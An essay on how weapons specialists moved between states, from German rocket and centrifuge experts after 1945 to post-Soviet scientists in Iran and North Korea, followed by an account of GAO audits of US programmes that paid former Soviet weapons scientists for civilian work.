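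At first the Soviets also used German rocket engineers in Germany, where Soviet specialists arrived in 1945 and worked alongside them to learn how to build the V-2. Then, in the early hours of 22 October 1946, secret police and soldiers carried out Operation Osoaviakhim, rounding up more than 2,500 specialists in the Soviet zone and Berlin and putting them on trains to the Soviet Union with about 4,000 family members. Most of the atomic scientists had gone earlier, some of them willingly. Heinz Barwich, a physicist at Siemens, followed the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, who had decided to work in the Soviet Union.

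The Soviet Union had its own bomb project, its own rocket engineers and, through Klaus Fuchs, stolen American plans. But according to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, in 1945 it had too few trained people and laboratories to carry out an independent atomic programme properly. The Germans helped most with producing uranium metal and with separating the uranium isotope that works in a bomb from the one that does not. Günter Wirths, a chemist who worked on the metal, won a Stalin Prize. The Soviets thought that captured uranium had saved them at least a year, and they could have taken the uranium without taking any scientists.

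German rocket specialists saved the Soviets time in the first two years but mattered little after about 1947, as the Soviets intended. The Soviets housed a large part of the group on an island in a lake northwest of Moscow and set it design problems. Soviet engineers collected the answers, questioned the Germans about them and took the ideas back to their own bureaus. The Germans rarely learned what became of their work. The Americans gave their German specialists careers and got decades of new work from them. The Soviets mostly got what their Germans already knew, but they could let the Germans go more easily because they had told them so little.

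### The cooling-off period and Gernot Zippe

Before sending home Germans who had done secret work, the Soviets moved them to unclassified research and kept them there until they judged that the Germans' knowledge was out of date. This cooling-off period usually lasted a few years for specialists from the atomic project. Most of the rocket engineers went home in the early 1950s, and many of the atomic specialists followed in the mid-1950s.

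The delay made sense for protecting knowledge of the Soviet programme, because a rocket engineer who had seen no secret work since 1950 could describe the programme only as it was then. Western intelligence officers still wanted that information, and ran a programme called Dragon Return to find and question returnees. In 1951 an official in Washington asked whether Dragon Return might conflict with Project 63, the new name for the American denial effort, according to a file released by the CIA (1951).

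The Soviets also hoped that their German atomic specialists would settle in East Germany, and the two governments drew up a list of people to keep there. Some left anyway, including Wirths, who went to work for Degussa, a West German company. Barwich at first stayed in the East and rose to direct its main nuclear research institute, but he defected in 1964.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, is the hardest case for the method. The Soviets found him among their prisoners of war and put him in a group of about 60 Germans and Austrians under the physicist Max Steenbeck. The group developed a centrifuge for enriching uranium that was simpler and used far less electricity than the process the Americans relied on. When Soviet engineers took over the work, the authorities kept Zippe on harmless research in Kyiv for about two years, and he went home in 1956 without his notes.

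At a conference in Amsterdam the next year, Zippe found that Western researchers were well behind his work in the Soviet Union. The University of Virginia hired him, and by 1960 he had rebuilt the machine from memory and described it in an unclassified report. The US government then asked its allies to keep such work secret. Zippe returned to Europe and worked for Degussa and later Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up around 1970. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

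The cooling-off period failed here because Zippe's method was as valuable after two years in Kyiv as it had been before. A delay protects a programme that keeps advancing beyond what its former staff remember, but it does little to protect a single good method that nobody else has found. An unpublished method for training AI models could also keep its value through a delay, if no other developer found it in the meantime.

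It is less certain how much difference Zippe made. The United States already had large enrichment plants of another kind, and the same university had worked on centrifuges during the war. German and Dutch groups were also building centrifuges before he returned to the field, so the West would probably have had a good one eventually. Zippe brought a working design and, perhaps as important, the knowledge that it could work. Hiring him did not keep that knowledge from spreading either, because the Americans learned what he knew and then let him publish it and leave.

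### The German engineers in Egypt

West Germany had little work for rocket engineers in the late 1950s. The Allies had banned aircraft and missile work after the war, and the industry had only begun to recover. Several veterans of the German programme had spent years working for France. When President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt wanted missiles that neither Washington nor Moscow controlled, he could hire these engineers. Eugen Sänger, the best known of them, directed a research institute in Stuttgart. He gave up his Egyptian work in 1961 under pressure from the West German government, but some of his colleagues went to Cairo.

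Egypt had money and a site, Factory 333, but almost no experience of building rockets. It tested several with the Germans' help in July 1962 and paraded its rockets through Cairo two days later. It still lacked a reliable guidance system, and only a few of the foreigners worked on guidance.

Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, answered with Operation Damocles. In September 1962 Heinz Krug, whose Munich company bought parts for the project, disappeared. In November a parcel bomb badly injured the secretary of one of the leading engineers, and another killed five Egyptians at the factory. A gunman shot at a guidance specialist in Germany and missed. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested an Israeli agent and Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked for the Egyptians and changed sides, for threatening the daughter of another guidance specialist. The scandal embarrassed Israel, and its prime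 minister, David Ben-Gurion, demanded the resignation of the Mossad's director, Isser Harel. The campaign largely stopped.

Israel then relied more on diplomacy and pressed the West German government. The government did not want to ban its citizens from working abroad, but it could help them find good jobs in the country's growing aerospace industry. Accounts of when the Germans left range from the end of 1963 to 1965. The missile project never produced a dependable weapon, and Egypt later got missiles from the Soviet Union.

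The threats and the offers overlapped, so nobody can be certain which worked. The timing gives some support to the offers, because most of the engineers were still in Egypt after six months of bombs and threats, and they left once they had somewhere to go. But a job in Munich must have looked better to someone who was afraid to open his post, and Israel's spy in Cairo, Wolfgang Lotz, kept working against the scientists until his arrest in 1965. The project also had problems of its own. Israel's military intelligence had thought from early on that the Mossad exaggerated the danger, and if that was right, the campaign killed people to stop a programme that was likely to fail.

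Egypt depended heavily on a handful of people, so removing them could work. If Egyptian engineers had already learned to do the guidance work themselves, their teachers' departure would have mattered much less.

### Qian Xuesen

China got its most valuable rocket scientist from the United States. Qian Xuesen moved there from Shanghai as a student in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany with his teacher, Theodore von Kármán, to assess German missile work for the American military.

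In 1950, during the anti-communist scare, the US government withdrew his security clearance. He tried to leave for China, but officials refused to let him go, and customs officers in Los Angeles impounded eight cases of his luggage. For the next five years he lived under surveillance and reported to the authorities every month.

Krige (2018), in *Representing the Life of an Outstanding Chinese Aeronautical Engineer*, questions the usual explanation that Qian's treatment was simply about communism. The order to seize his luggage does not mention his politics. It relies on laws on neutrality, espionage and export control, and it covers technical papers "both classified and unclassified", so the government was treating his knowledge as an export. At the same time, the immigration service found that he could be deported as a communist, so one part of the government wanted to expel him while another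 would not let him leave. In 1955 the United States let him go in exchange for Americans China had captured in the Korean War.

China then had few engineers trained in rocketry and no missile industry. It put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy in 1956. He drew on what he had learned in America about control theory, operational research and planning. He also kept up with American methods after he left, and in the 1960s he brought the Chinese space programme a scheduling technique the US Navy had used for its Polaris missile. He and his team developed a medium-range missile in 1965.

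Qian didn't do this alone. Thousands of Chinese engineers did the work, and the Soviet Union supplied sample missiles and advisers until the two countries fell out in 1960. The museum describes a leap from imitation to independent Chinese research. Krige calls this disingenuous, because it is almost impossible to separate what a team learned in one country from what it learned in another. For the same reason, it is hard to credit the whole programme to Qian. He probably saved China some years because he knew which problems mattered and how to organise people around them, knowledge that China would not have gained from papers in a suitcase.

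The five-year delay kept him from recent secrets but gained the United States very little. China had no missile programme for him to join before 1956, and he could still organise one in 1955. His treatment may also have settled where his loyalty lay. According to the museum, he had always meant to go home, but the museum has a reason to say so because it presents him as a patriot, and he had applied for American citizenship in 1949. If he might otherwise have stayed, the government first made him want to leave and then held him until he was useful to China.

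### The experts who changed little

Zippe, the engineers in Egypt and Qian are well known because their moves had consequences. A list of famous cases therefore makes experts look more dangerous than they usually are, and it cannot be used to estimate what share of those who move give another state a weapon. More than 2,500 people went to the Soviet Union in a single night's operation, but histories of proliferation rarely name any of them. The list also understates the danger in one respect, because it omits engineers who stayed at home thanks to a decent job offer.

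Some less famous moves had modest results, even though the designers were experienced and had government backing. In the 1950s German teams tried to develop military jets in Spain, Argentina, Egypt and India, as Logan notes in a discussion of Neufeld's work. The aircraft designer Kurt Tank worked first in Argentina and then in India, where he led the design of a fighter called the Marut. It entered service, but India could not get a powerful enough engine for it.

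Egypt had the same trouble with its own fighter and hired Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian who had designed engines for years in the Soviet Union after the war. The Soviets had let him leave in the 1950s with his skills intact, much as they did Zippe. Brandner's engine ran, and he stayed on after the rocket engineers left, but Egypt cancelled the aircraft in 1969 before it entered service.

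## Case histories: weapons skills that leaked after 1991

The German specialists' careers are now well documented. The cases since 1991 are less certain, because many came to light through intelligence agencies, exile groups or unnamed scientists, and the people accused often deny them. Who went where is usually clearer than what the buyer learned.

### The missile engineers bound for North Korea

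In February 1992 Anatoliy Rubtsov began recruiting in Miass, a town in the Urals where the Makeyev Design Bureau developed missiles for Soviet submarines. He posed as a Russian official but worked for North Korea, and he offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month. Ten of his recruits travelled to North Korea that August to check that the jobs were real. Russian police stopped a group of 32 engineers at a Moscow airport on 15 October and a second group on 5 November, bringing the total to 64. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* assembled this account from press reports of the time.

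This is the best-established case. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* reports that experts who disagreed about almost everything else in North Korea's missile programme accepted that the arrests had happened. The details are less certain. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, dates the arrests to August 1993, gives the pay as $1,200 a month and counts family members among the travellers. The arrests must have happened earlier, since South Korean radio reported them in December 1992. The evidence that nuclear physicists also tried to leave is much weaker. In one report, police stopped 36 physicists at Khabarovsk airport, which reportedly had no flights to North Korea.

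Russia ended the scheme through police action and diplomacy. It held the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months and then sent its members home. Its deputy foreign minister threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists. Redirection grants played no part, because the ISTC did not fund its first projects until 1994.

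Some Makeyev engineers probably reached North Korea later. American and South Korean intelligence officials concluded that both engineers and technical drawings had gone there, according to IOL. In 2000 this was still in dispute. Robert Schmucker, a German missile specialist, thought the North Korean missile was "a complete Russian system", while US intelligence agencies were sceptical that Russians were still running the work. North Korea's tests in 2016 strengthened the case for a transfer, because analysts generally regard two of the missiles as derived from a Makeyev design. Shuster (2018), in *Did Ukrainian Scientists Arm North Korea's Nuclear Power?*, goes further, arguing that the country could not launch warheads without Russian or Ukrainian technology. But similarities between missiles cannot show whether the design came through engineers, drawings or hardware.

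If the drawings left Russia in the early 1990s, North Korea took more than twenty years to use them because it lacked the materials, engineering skill and machine tools. So the leak looked harmless for two decades, but became dangerous once the buyer had acquired what it was missing.

One attempt to redirect weapons scientists to civilian work may even have helped spread the designs. In 1993 American investors agreed with Makeyev to turn its missiles into satellite launchers, partly to keep its engineers away from hostile states, and they produced brochures advertising the missiles. The venture needed a waiver under an arms control treaty, never got it, and had failed by 1995. Michael Elleman, a former missile scientist, assumes that Makeyev pitched some of the same proposals to North Korea.

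### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

Danilenko worked for almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, the bomb laboratory in the Urals, and left in 1989 for a civilian institute in Ukraine. In 1995 he was looking for work and contacted the Iranian Embassy, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. He offered to help Iran make nanodiamonds, tiny industrial diamonds produced with explosives. The man who hired him headed Iran's Physics Research Centre, which then ran the country's secret nuclear work.

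The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, described him without naming him. IAEA (2011) confirmed through three separate routes, including the man himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. It reported "strong indications" that his work had assisted Iranian explosives research relevant to a nuclear weapon. The agency's final assessment, IAEA (2015), described the same information in weaker terms, saying only that Iran "could have benefitted" from him. Iran confirmed his presence but maintained that he had worked on nanodiamonds.

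Danilenko told RFE/RL that he had lectured only on making diamonds, and that Iran would not have let him leave so freely if he had known its secrets. The journalist Porter argued in *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons* (2011) that Danilenko had been a diamond specialist from the start of his career and that the agency had relied on an unchecked claim from a member state, probably Israel. *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (Global Issues, 2011) reported that a former inspector also rejected the agency's related claim about a test chamber.

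Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, used the scientific literature to answer Porter. Danilenko's published account of his early diamond work covers only the first half of the 1960s, and he has not said what else he did at the laboratory. His research group studied the physics of explosions for the weapons programme, and his own papers from the late 1980s are about explosives and measuring their effects. Gorwitz concedes that public sources do not show how much Danilenko told the Iranians. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, later studied documents that Israel had taken from an Iranian archive. FDD (2019) called the help of at least one former Soviet weapons expert "key", but withheld part of the evidence because of proliferation concerns.

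He was certainly in Iran, and he very probably knew things that a bomb programme could use. It remains unproven how much he passed on and whether he meant to. He told the IAEA that he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes. His civilian trade and the weapons work drew on the same knowledge, so he could have taught a course useful to a bomb programme without ever discussing a bomb. A redirection programme might have considered diamond work an ideal civilian project for him.

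### Iran and the biological institutes

Iranian visitors to the former Soviet biological institutes usually asked about scientific exchanges or commercial contacts. Mehdi Rezayat, a pharmacologist who described himself as a scientific adviser to Iran's president, made many of the first approaches. Two Russian scientists said the Iranians explicitly invited them to help develop biological weapons, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

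The New York Times reported in December 1998 that at least five scientists had gone to Iran, though some experts thought such stories exaggerated. Smithson (1999) checked the report for *Toxic Archipelago* by interviewing people in Moscow and Washington. The director of a biological institute and more than one US official called the article accurate. Russian biologists remembered colleagues who had gone to Iran to teach or to study AIDS, including one from the bioweapons institute at Obolensk who had since returned. An American official told her that scientists from Moscow's Gamaleya Institute had spent a year in Iran in 1994. Nearly all of her sources were anonymous, and some may have been repeating one another, but the travel itself is well supported.

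The purpose of the travel is less clear. The biologists were convinced that their colleagues did not know they were being recruited for weapons work. Claims about the results are weaker still. In 1995 a London newspaper reported that Russian experts had given Iran a "quantum leap forward" in biological weapons. In 1999 an Iranian opposition group, which had an obvious interest in alarming Western governments, asserted that several Russians were working for the defence ministry.

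Igor Domaradskij, the former Obolensk director, offered his services to the Chinese Embassy in 1992 and to the president of Kalmykia, a small republic inside Russia, in May 1993. Neither replied. The only source is Domaradskij's own memoir, but he had little reason to invent something so discreditable. A few years later, however, Iranian recruiters were visiting institutes like his.

### Deals by institutes and officials

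The training of Iranian students in St Petersburg, which Parrish and Robinson call "brain drain through training", is about as well established as the airport arrests, because the Russian government itself closed the programme. How the students later used their education is not publicly known.

The one prominent suspect in the chemical weapons field was an administrator, General Anatolii Kuntsevich, who chaired the Russian presidential committee that was supposed to dismantle the chemical and biological weapons complexes. President Yeltsin dismissed him in April 1994, after it became known that he had agreed to sell equipment and chemical ingredients to a Syrian laboratory. In 1999, Smithson found no sign that any chemical weapons scientist had passed on weapons skills.

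Other deals also went through official channels. In 1998 the director of a Russian institute for plant diseases led a delegation to Tehran and gave the Iranians information on destroying crops, according to a Moscow newspaper. UN inspectors in Iraq found a document describing long negotiations with an official Russian delegation that ended in a 1995 agreement on the sale of a large fermentation vessel. Nobody has established whether the vessel arrived.

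The table sorts the post-Soviet cases by who arranged the transfer.

| Case | Who arranged it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Missile engineers, 1992 | A recruiter working for North Korea | Attempt certain, later help probable |
| Danilenko, about 1996 to 2002 | He did, with an Iranian state centre | Presence certain, weapons help disputed |
| Biologists in Iran, 1990s | Iranian delegations to institutes | Travel well supported, purpose unclear |
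| Domaradskij, 1992 and 1993 | He did | His own word, no transfer |
| Students in St Petersburg, to 1998 | A Russian university | Training certain, results unknown |
| Kuntsevich and Syria, 1994 | A senior Russian official | Dismissal certain, extent unclear |
| Crop disease delegation, 1998 | An institute's director | One press report |
| Fermentation vessel, 1995 | An official Russian delegation | Deal documented, delivery unknown |

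Only Danilenko and Domaradskij fit the popular picture of a lone scientist who offers himself to a foreign government. In most of the other cases, an organisation or official did the selling, or a foreign state did the recruiting. Grants to individual scientists could do little to prevent such deals.

### South Africa, Libya and Iraq

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Some of the workers it dismissed then threatened to disclose nuclear secrets unless they received more money. Public accounts are thin and no sale is known, but the episode shows that an idled expert can use secrets against a former employer without any foreign buyer. Fair severance pay would have been a cheap precaution against such threats.

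A better-documented leak involved South African firms. In 2004 police raided an engineering company near Johannesburg that had built equipment for a Libyan uranium enrichment plant on an order from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer who had earlier supplied South Africa's own nuclear programme, pleaded guilty in 2007. In this case, the people with the skills stayed at home and supplied finished equipment.

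Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003. It had bought most of its enrichment equipment abroad and had few people who could run it, so it had far fewer experts to redirect than Russia did. The United States and Britain supported civilian work for these experts, much of it at a nuclear research centre near Tripoli. The US Energy Department extended its redirection programme to Libya, at a cost that auditors later questioned.

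The United States tried redirection in Iraq while it was occupying the country. In December 2003 the State Department announced a centre in Baghdad that would pay former weapons scientists for civilian work to help rebuild Iraq. Violence soon made it dangerous for Iraqis to be seen working with Americans, and American forces were holding some of the best-known weapons scientists in prison. An article published by the Arms Control Association argues that the later programmes outside the former Soviet Union also inherited bureaucratic habits from the Russian ones.

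At least one Iraqi expert joined a terrorist group. In January 2015 US Central Command announced that an airstrike had killed Abu Malik, a chemical weapons engineer for Islamic State. He had worked at Saddam Hussein's main chemical weapons plant and joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005, after the redirection effort began. The announcement came from the force that killed him, but other reporting confirms that Islamic State made and used crude chemical weapons. People willing to join an insurgency against an occupying army may not accept research grants from the occupier.

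### Killing the experts instead

The coercive alternative to redirecting weapons scientists is to kill them. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins, widely believed to be working for Israel, killed four Iranian scientists connected with the nuclear programme. In 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run Iran's nuclear weapons project, the AMAD Plan. In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 more scientists in its attack on Iran, according to its ambassador to France. All these men worked for the state that wanted their knowledge. No government could decently do the same to idle scientists who had done nothing wrong, and nearly everyone in the Soviet complex was in that position.

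Iran began preserving the knowledge long before the first killing. It stopped the AMAD Plan abruptly in late 2003, but staff stayed on to record what each project had achieved, according to information that member states gave the IAEA. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker found in the captured archive that Iran was deciding in mid-2003 how to disperse the programme's parts (*Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*). By 2010, then, much of the explicit knowledge was on paper, and the killings could remove only the tacit knowledge.

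Most of those who have spoken publicly think enough survived for Iran to rebuild. Former senior Israeli intelligence and security officials said in July 2026 that Iran still had the expertise to do so, according to Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026). In November the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai judged that the strikes had delayed the programme significantly but that Iran kept the resources to restore it, according to Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026). Iranian officials agree, at least that the knowledge survived. Press TV's *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026) reports one official's vow that the country will not abandon its programme, which Iran calls peaceful.

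This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sides have motives for what they say. Iran wants to look unbeaten, and Israelis who favour further pressure need the programme to be capable of recovery to justify it. David Albright's contrary view, that the killings made a working bomb less certain, is at least as plausible for the skills that only a few people had. An attempt to build a weapon without the men who were killed would be the best test, but no such attempt is publicly known.

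The killings may also affect who enters the field. Some students will be afraid to study nuclear physics, while others may feel called to it. The Iranian state encourages the latter group. Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honours the scientists killed in two wars as martyrs.

### How small the known leak is

The people from the former Soviet complex whom public sources count as having gone abroad total 16: the ten engineers who went to inspect the jobs in North Korea, the five biologists in Iran, and Danilenko. That is between two and five in every ten thousand of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists. The Gamaleya group and any Makeyev engineers who travelled later would raise the figure, but even ten times as many people would be less than 1%.

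Many people had a reason to go. By Smithson's figures, staff at seven chemical and biological institutes fell from about 13,100 in 1990 to about 6,200 in 1999. She heard that the engineers who left mostly found jobs with biotechnology companies around Moscow, and that the scientists went into banks and computing. About 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian arm of the bioweapons programme, had emigrated by 1995, many to the United States and Europe. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

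The count is a minimum because nobody can make a full one. Inspectors account for uranium by the gram, but the Acronym Institute noted in the 1990s that governments had developed virtually no multilateral equivalent for expertise. Buyer and seller both want secrecy, and work done by e-mail leaves no travel record. Danilenko's name became public only in 2011, some fifteen years after he arrived in Iran, because inspectors were already investigating the programme he allegedly helped. Some of the reported cases may be false, but a real case can stay hidden much more easily than an invented one can survive years of scrutiny.

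The total number of experts is uncertain too. *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011) reports that some American programmes asked former Soviet scientists to identify their own weapons knowledge on a short checklist, and that hardly anyone verified the answers. In a 2005 RAND briefing, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues argue that the threat also includes skilled technicians, retirees, and key administrators and support staff who can provide sensitive information. Programmes that concentrated on senior weapons scientists would have paid such people little or nothing. Kuntsevich illustrates this wider threat, since his value to Syria lay mainly in what his position let him arrange.

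Parachini and colleagues think that barriers and disincentives to a sale were critical in keeping the number of cases low. A simple supply-and-demand model leaves these out, and so predicts many sales from thousands of poor experts and a few rich buyers. The barriers would have existed without the grants, so the low count cannot be credited to the grants alone. Several appear in the cases above. Police stopped the missile engineers, the Chinese Embassy ignored Domaradskij, and most Russians did not want to live in Tehran or Pyongyang. A seller also risked prison, and Albright thinks Danilenko could still face arrest under Russia's security laws if he admitted to helping with a weapon.

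The grants may well have added to these refusals. *World at Risk*, the report of a US commission on weapons of mass destruction, judged that the scientist programmes had considerable successes which "proved hard to quantify". Leaks that never happened cannot be counted. When Valeriy Lipkin's institute turned down the Iranians in 1997, its state funding had fallen to about a twentieth of the Soviet level, yet it kept its staff of around 1,000 through the decade. It may have refused on principle, because it had other income, or because its scientists preferred Moscow, and we cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

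## What government auditors found

Auditors can at least check who received the grants and what work they did in return. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, published four such audits of the American programmes.

The first, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), examined the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paid for research that might lead to a product. It covered 79 projects and 15 institutes, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a short notice of the report. Two more audits followed in May 2001. For the one on the science centres, GAO visited nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine and examined 35 of the 590 projects that the United States had funded there. It chose institutes that together covered nuclear, chemical, biological and missile work. The other, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*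 (2001), reviewed all 26 projects of the Nuclear Cities Initiative. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), GAO returned to the programme it had audited in 1999 and sampled 207 of its 929 projects.

The auditors chose the 2001 science-centre sample and the 2007 sample by judgement, not at random. In 2007 they favoured active and expensive projects and included all 50 that the Energy Department called commercial successes. The percentages they reported for these samples may therefore not hold for a whole programme.

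### How many scientists the centres reached

In 2000, 6,544 senior weapons scientists worked on science-centre projects with State Department money. That was 9% to 22% of the 30,000 to 75,000 who had worked in the Soviet complex at its collapse. Since 1994 the department had paid about 9,700 different people, roughly an eighth to a third of the total, and all donors together had paid about 21,000.

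The State Department replied, based on anecdotal evidence, that the donors had reached about half of all senior weapons scientists. That would be right if there had been about 42,000, well within the range, but nobody knew the total. The percentages also understate the share of remaining scientists the grants reached, because many of the original group had retired, died or changed jobs by 2000.

An overall percentage can also hide important gaps. The four closed military biological institutes mattered most, because Russia's plans for the biological weapons capability it inherited were unclear. The count of senior scientists relied on unchecked certificates from their governments.

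Most of these scientists worked on their projects for only a small part of the year, as GAO found from the centres' records.

| Days worked in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51 to 100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101 to 150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151 to 200 | 447 | 7% |
| Over 200 | 207 | 3% |

Three quarters of the group worked 100 days or less, or at most about four and a half months. Assuming each person worked the midpoint of their range, the whole group worked about 450,000 days, roughly what 2,000 people would work full-time in a year. The grants therefore filled very little of the weapons complex's working time, but they mattered much more as income. Fifty days at $20 a day paid $1,000, more than the roughly $880 that someone on the average Russian wage earned in a full working year.

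The centres kept fairly good control over the days they paid for. Pentagon auditors carried out 84 checks in 1999 and 2000 and found that some scientists had claimed the number of days in the project plan instead of the number they had worked, but most of these said they had worked more than they claimed. At one Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had done the work, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute had resolved the problem. The worst case that officials in Kyiv could recall was a scientist who had charged for days spent in hospital, and he paid the money back.

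But nobody tracked the rest of a scientist's working year. The State Department said doing so would be impractical, though it kept in touch with some past and current participants.

### How much of the money stayed in America

From 1994 to June 1998 the Energy Department's programme spent $63.5 million, of which 63% stayed in the United States, mostly at the department's own national laboratories. The institutes got $23.7 million. Taxes and overheads reduced the amount that reached their scientists, but GAO could not establish how much the scientists received.

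Waller's hostile article *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists* (1999) quotes the auditors as finding that the department did not require "any receipts or other explanation" from the institutes. This is less scandalous than it sounds because, according to GAO's *U.S. Assistance to Russian Scientists*, the department bought research at a fixed price and paid when the institute delivered it. That is a sensible way to buy a product, but it does not show the buyer who earned the money, and this programme was meant to get money to particular people. After the 1999 audit, the department limited the laboratories to 35% of each project's funds and began paying scientists directly and tax-free.

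The Nuclear Cities Initiative had the same problem. By December 2000 it had spent $15.9 million, about 70% of it in the United States. Three quarters of what the laboratories spent there went to overhead and staff. The department called these start-up costs. A Russian deputy minister had expected 65% of the money to reach Russia and asked the auditors what had happened to it.

The most extreme case was Libya. The department spent $934,000 on work with Libya up to May 2007, of which 97% went to American laboratories and about $24,000 was spent in Libya. The department replied that the legal limit on laboratory spending applied to the programme as a whole, and that Libya was paying its own scientists. If so, the scientists did not need salaries, but they presumably needed help planning new work and more equipment than $24,000 could buy.

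Money for the former Soviet scientists was also slow to arrive, and a grant that comes a year late is little help to a scientist already tempted by a foreign offer. Scientists at nine of the 22 institutes GAO contacted in 2007 had waited three months to a year for payment, while the department held about $30 million in unspent funds.

### Who received it

In 2007 the auditors obtained payment records for 97 projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these people, 54% claimed no weapons experience, and they received 40% of the pay. The department's rules required at least 60% of a project's staff to have such experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Starting in fiscal year 2000, Congress had also barred the programme from supplementing the income of scientists who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction.

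Projects often paid people the department had not approved. A project to find useful biological compounds in Russia started with a list of 27 names but paid 152 people. Another, to develop boilers that burn straw, paid 24 people in Ukraine, only five of whom were on the original list.

The 54% figure is uncertain because it relies on scientists' own accounts of their backgrounds. Some may have hidden past weapons work. On one project where Pentagon auditors found that 90% of the staff had no weapons experience, American laboratory officials insisted that the participants had orders not to discuss it. Others may have exaggerated their experience to qualify. The department replied, in comments printed in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), that records for all its projects showed that most participants had a weapons background. The auditors had no way to check this, and doubted that the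 department had analysed so many records in the time it took to comment. Even if the department was right about most participants, the changed lists show that it sometimes did not know whom it was paying.

About 15% of the participants, 972 people, were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at ten of the 22 institutes said the programme helped them recruit, hire and keep younger scientists. The department answered that its rules allowed this and that projects sometimes needed young staff to succeed. Officials at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory argued that anyone at these institutes was a suitable recipient, because experts can pass on weapons skills to the next generation. Experts can do so, but by that argument the programme would never end, and it would be paying institutes to hire the people who might learn those skills.

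### How many jobs it created

After two years the Nuclear Cities Initiative employed about 370 people, mostly part-time, at a total cost of about $43,000 each. Russia said it needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs in these cities. About half of the projects paid for things like medical equipment and school exchanges, and were not designed to employ weapons scientists. The Energy Department thought these projects would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the company officials GAO interviewed said such improvements would make them more likely to invest.

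Eight projects aimed to build lasting businesses, and one had created jobs by then. Six former employees of the weapons institute in Snezhinsk had started a firm that sold and serviced bar-code equipment. The most successful venture the auditors saw was an American computer company that employed about 100 scientists, without government help, in Sarov, the closed city once called Arzamas-16. Some weapons scientists clearly had skills that a company would pay for, but few companies would put up with a city where visitors had to apply 45 days ahead and might still be refused.

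The department objected that two and a half years was too soon to judge, and that the initiative was also meant to shrink Russia's weapons complex by broadening the local economy. This was a fair point, as one project was turning weapons assembly buildings in Sarov into a factory for kidney dialysis supplies, which might eventually have employed 150 people or more. But the agreement with Russia expired, and the initiative ended in September 2006.

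The older Energy Department programme claimed 2,790 long-term private jobs by 2007. The auditors reviewed 48 of the 50 projects behind this figure and could not confirm many of the jobs. One institute that supposedly had 350 of them said it had never had more than 160, most of them part-time. The department credited a project on thorium reactor fuel with 510 jobs, but another of its contracts had paid for more than 400 of these, and no more than 12 people still worked on the project. An official at one company had calculated its number of jobs by dividing what the firm spent at the institutes by an engineer's average salary.

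Nearly a third of the 2,790 jobs were part-time. The department saw no problem with this, because a part-time job still ties a scientist to civilian work. It also said it had since confirmed the 350 jobs, but it did not give the auditors its evidence.

### When to stop paying

The State Department had a procedure for "graduating" institutes that no longer needed redirection money. It looked at whether an institute paid salaries regularly and could attract other funding. The Energy Department had no such procedure. In 2007 it was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered graduated. One was the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow. It had graduated in fiscal year 2003 and had since received Energy Department money for six new projects, some of them through a spin-off company.

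By then the original emergency had largely passed. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said they paid salaries regularly and saw little danger of staff leaving for countries of concern. A senior official of Russia's atomic energy agency said the programme was no longer relevant. Yet the Energy Department planned to support 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and to have found private jobs for 11,000 by 2019. It based these targets on a 1991 estimate that 60,000 experts were at risk, although it had accepted a figure of about 35,000 in 2006.

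The department argued that Russia's recovery was uneven, and that foreign recruiters might now go after particular experts even if a mass exodus was unlikely. The risk of targeted recruitment is a good reason to watch a small number of people closely, but not to pay 17,000. In its formal reply, the department conceded that it should think more about an exit strategy for Russia. A senior official said the programme had expanded into Iraq and Libya to stay relevant. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that Congress gave the programme $31 million for fiscal year 2008.

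### Whether the money sustained weapons institutes

Senator Jesse Helms, who had commissioned the 1999 audit, said it was "absolutely unacceptable" to give American taxpayers' money to scientists who were developing poison gas, biological agents and new nuclear weapons for Russia (Acronym Institute, 1999). The Jamestown Foundation reported that Leonard Spector, an Energy Department official, responded that the programmes' administrators had been especially careful about such conflicts.

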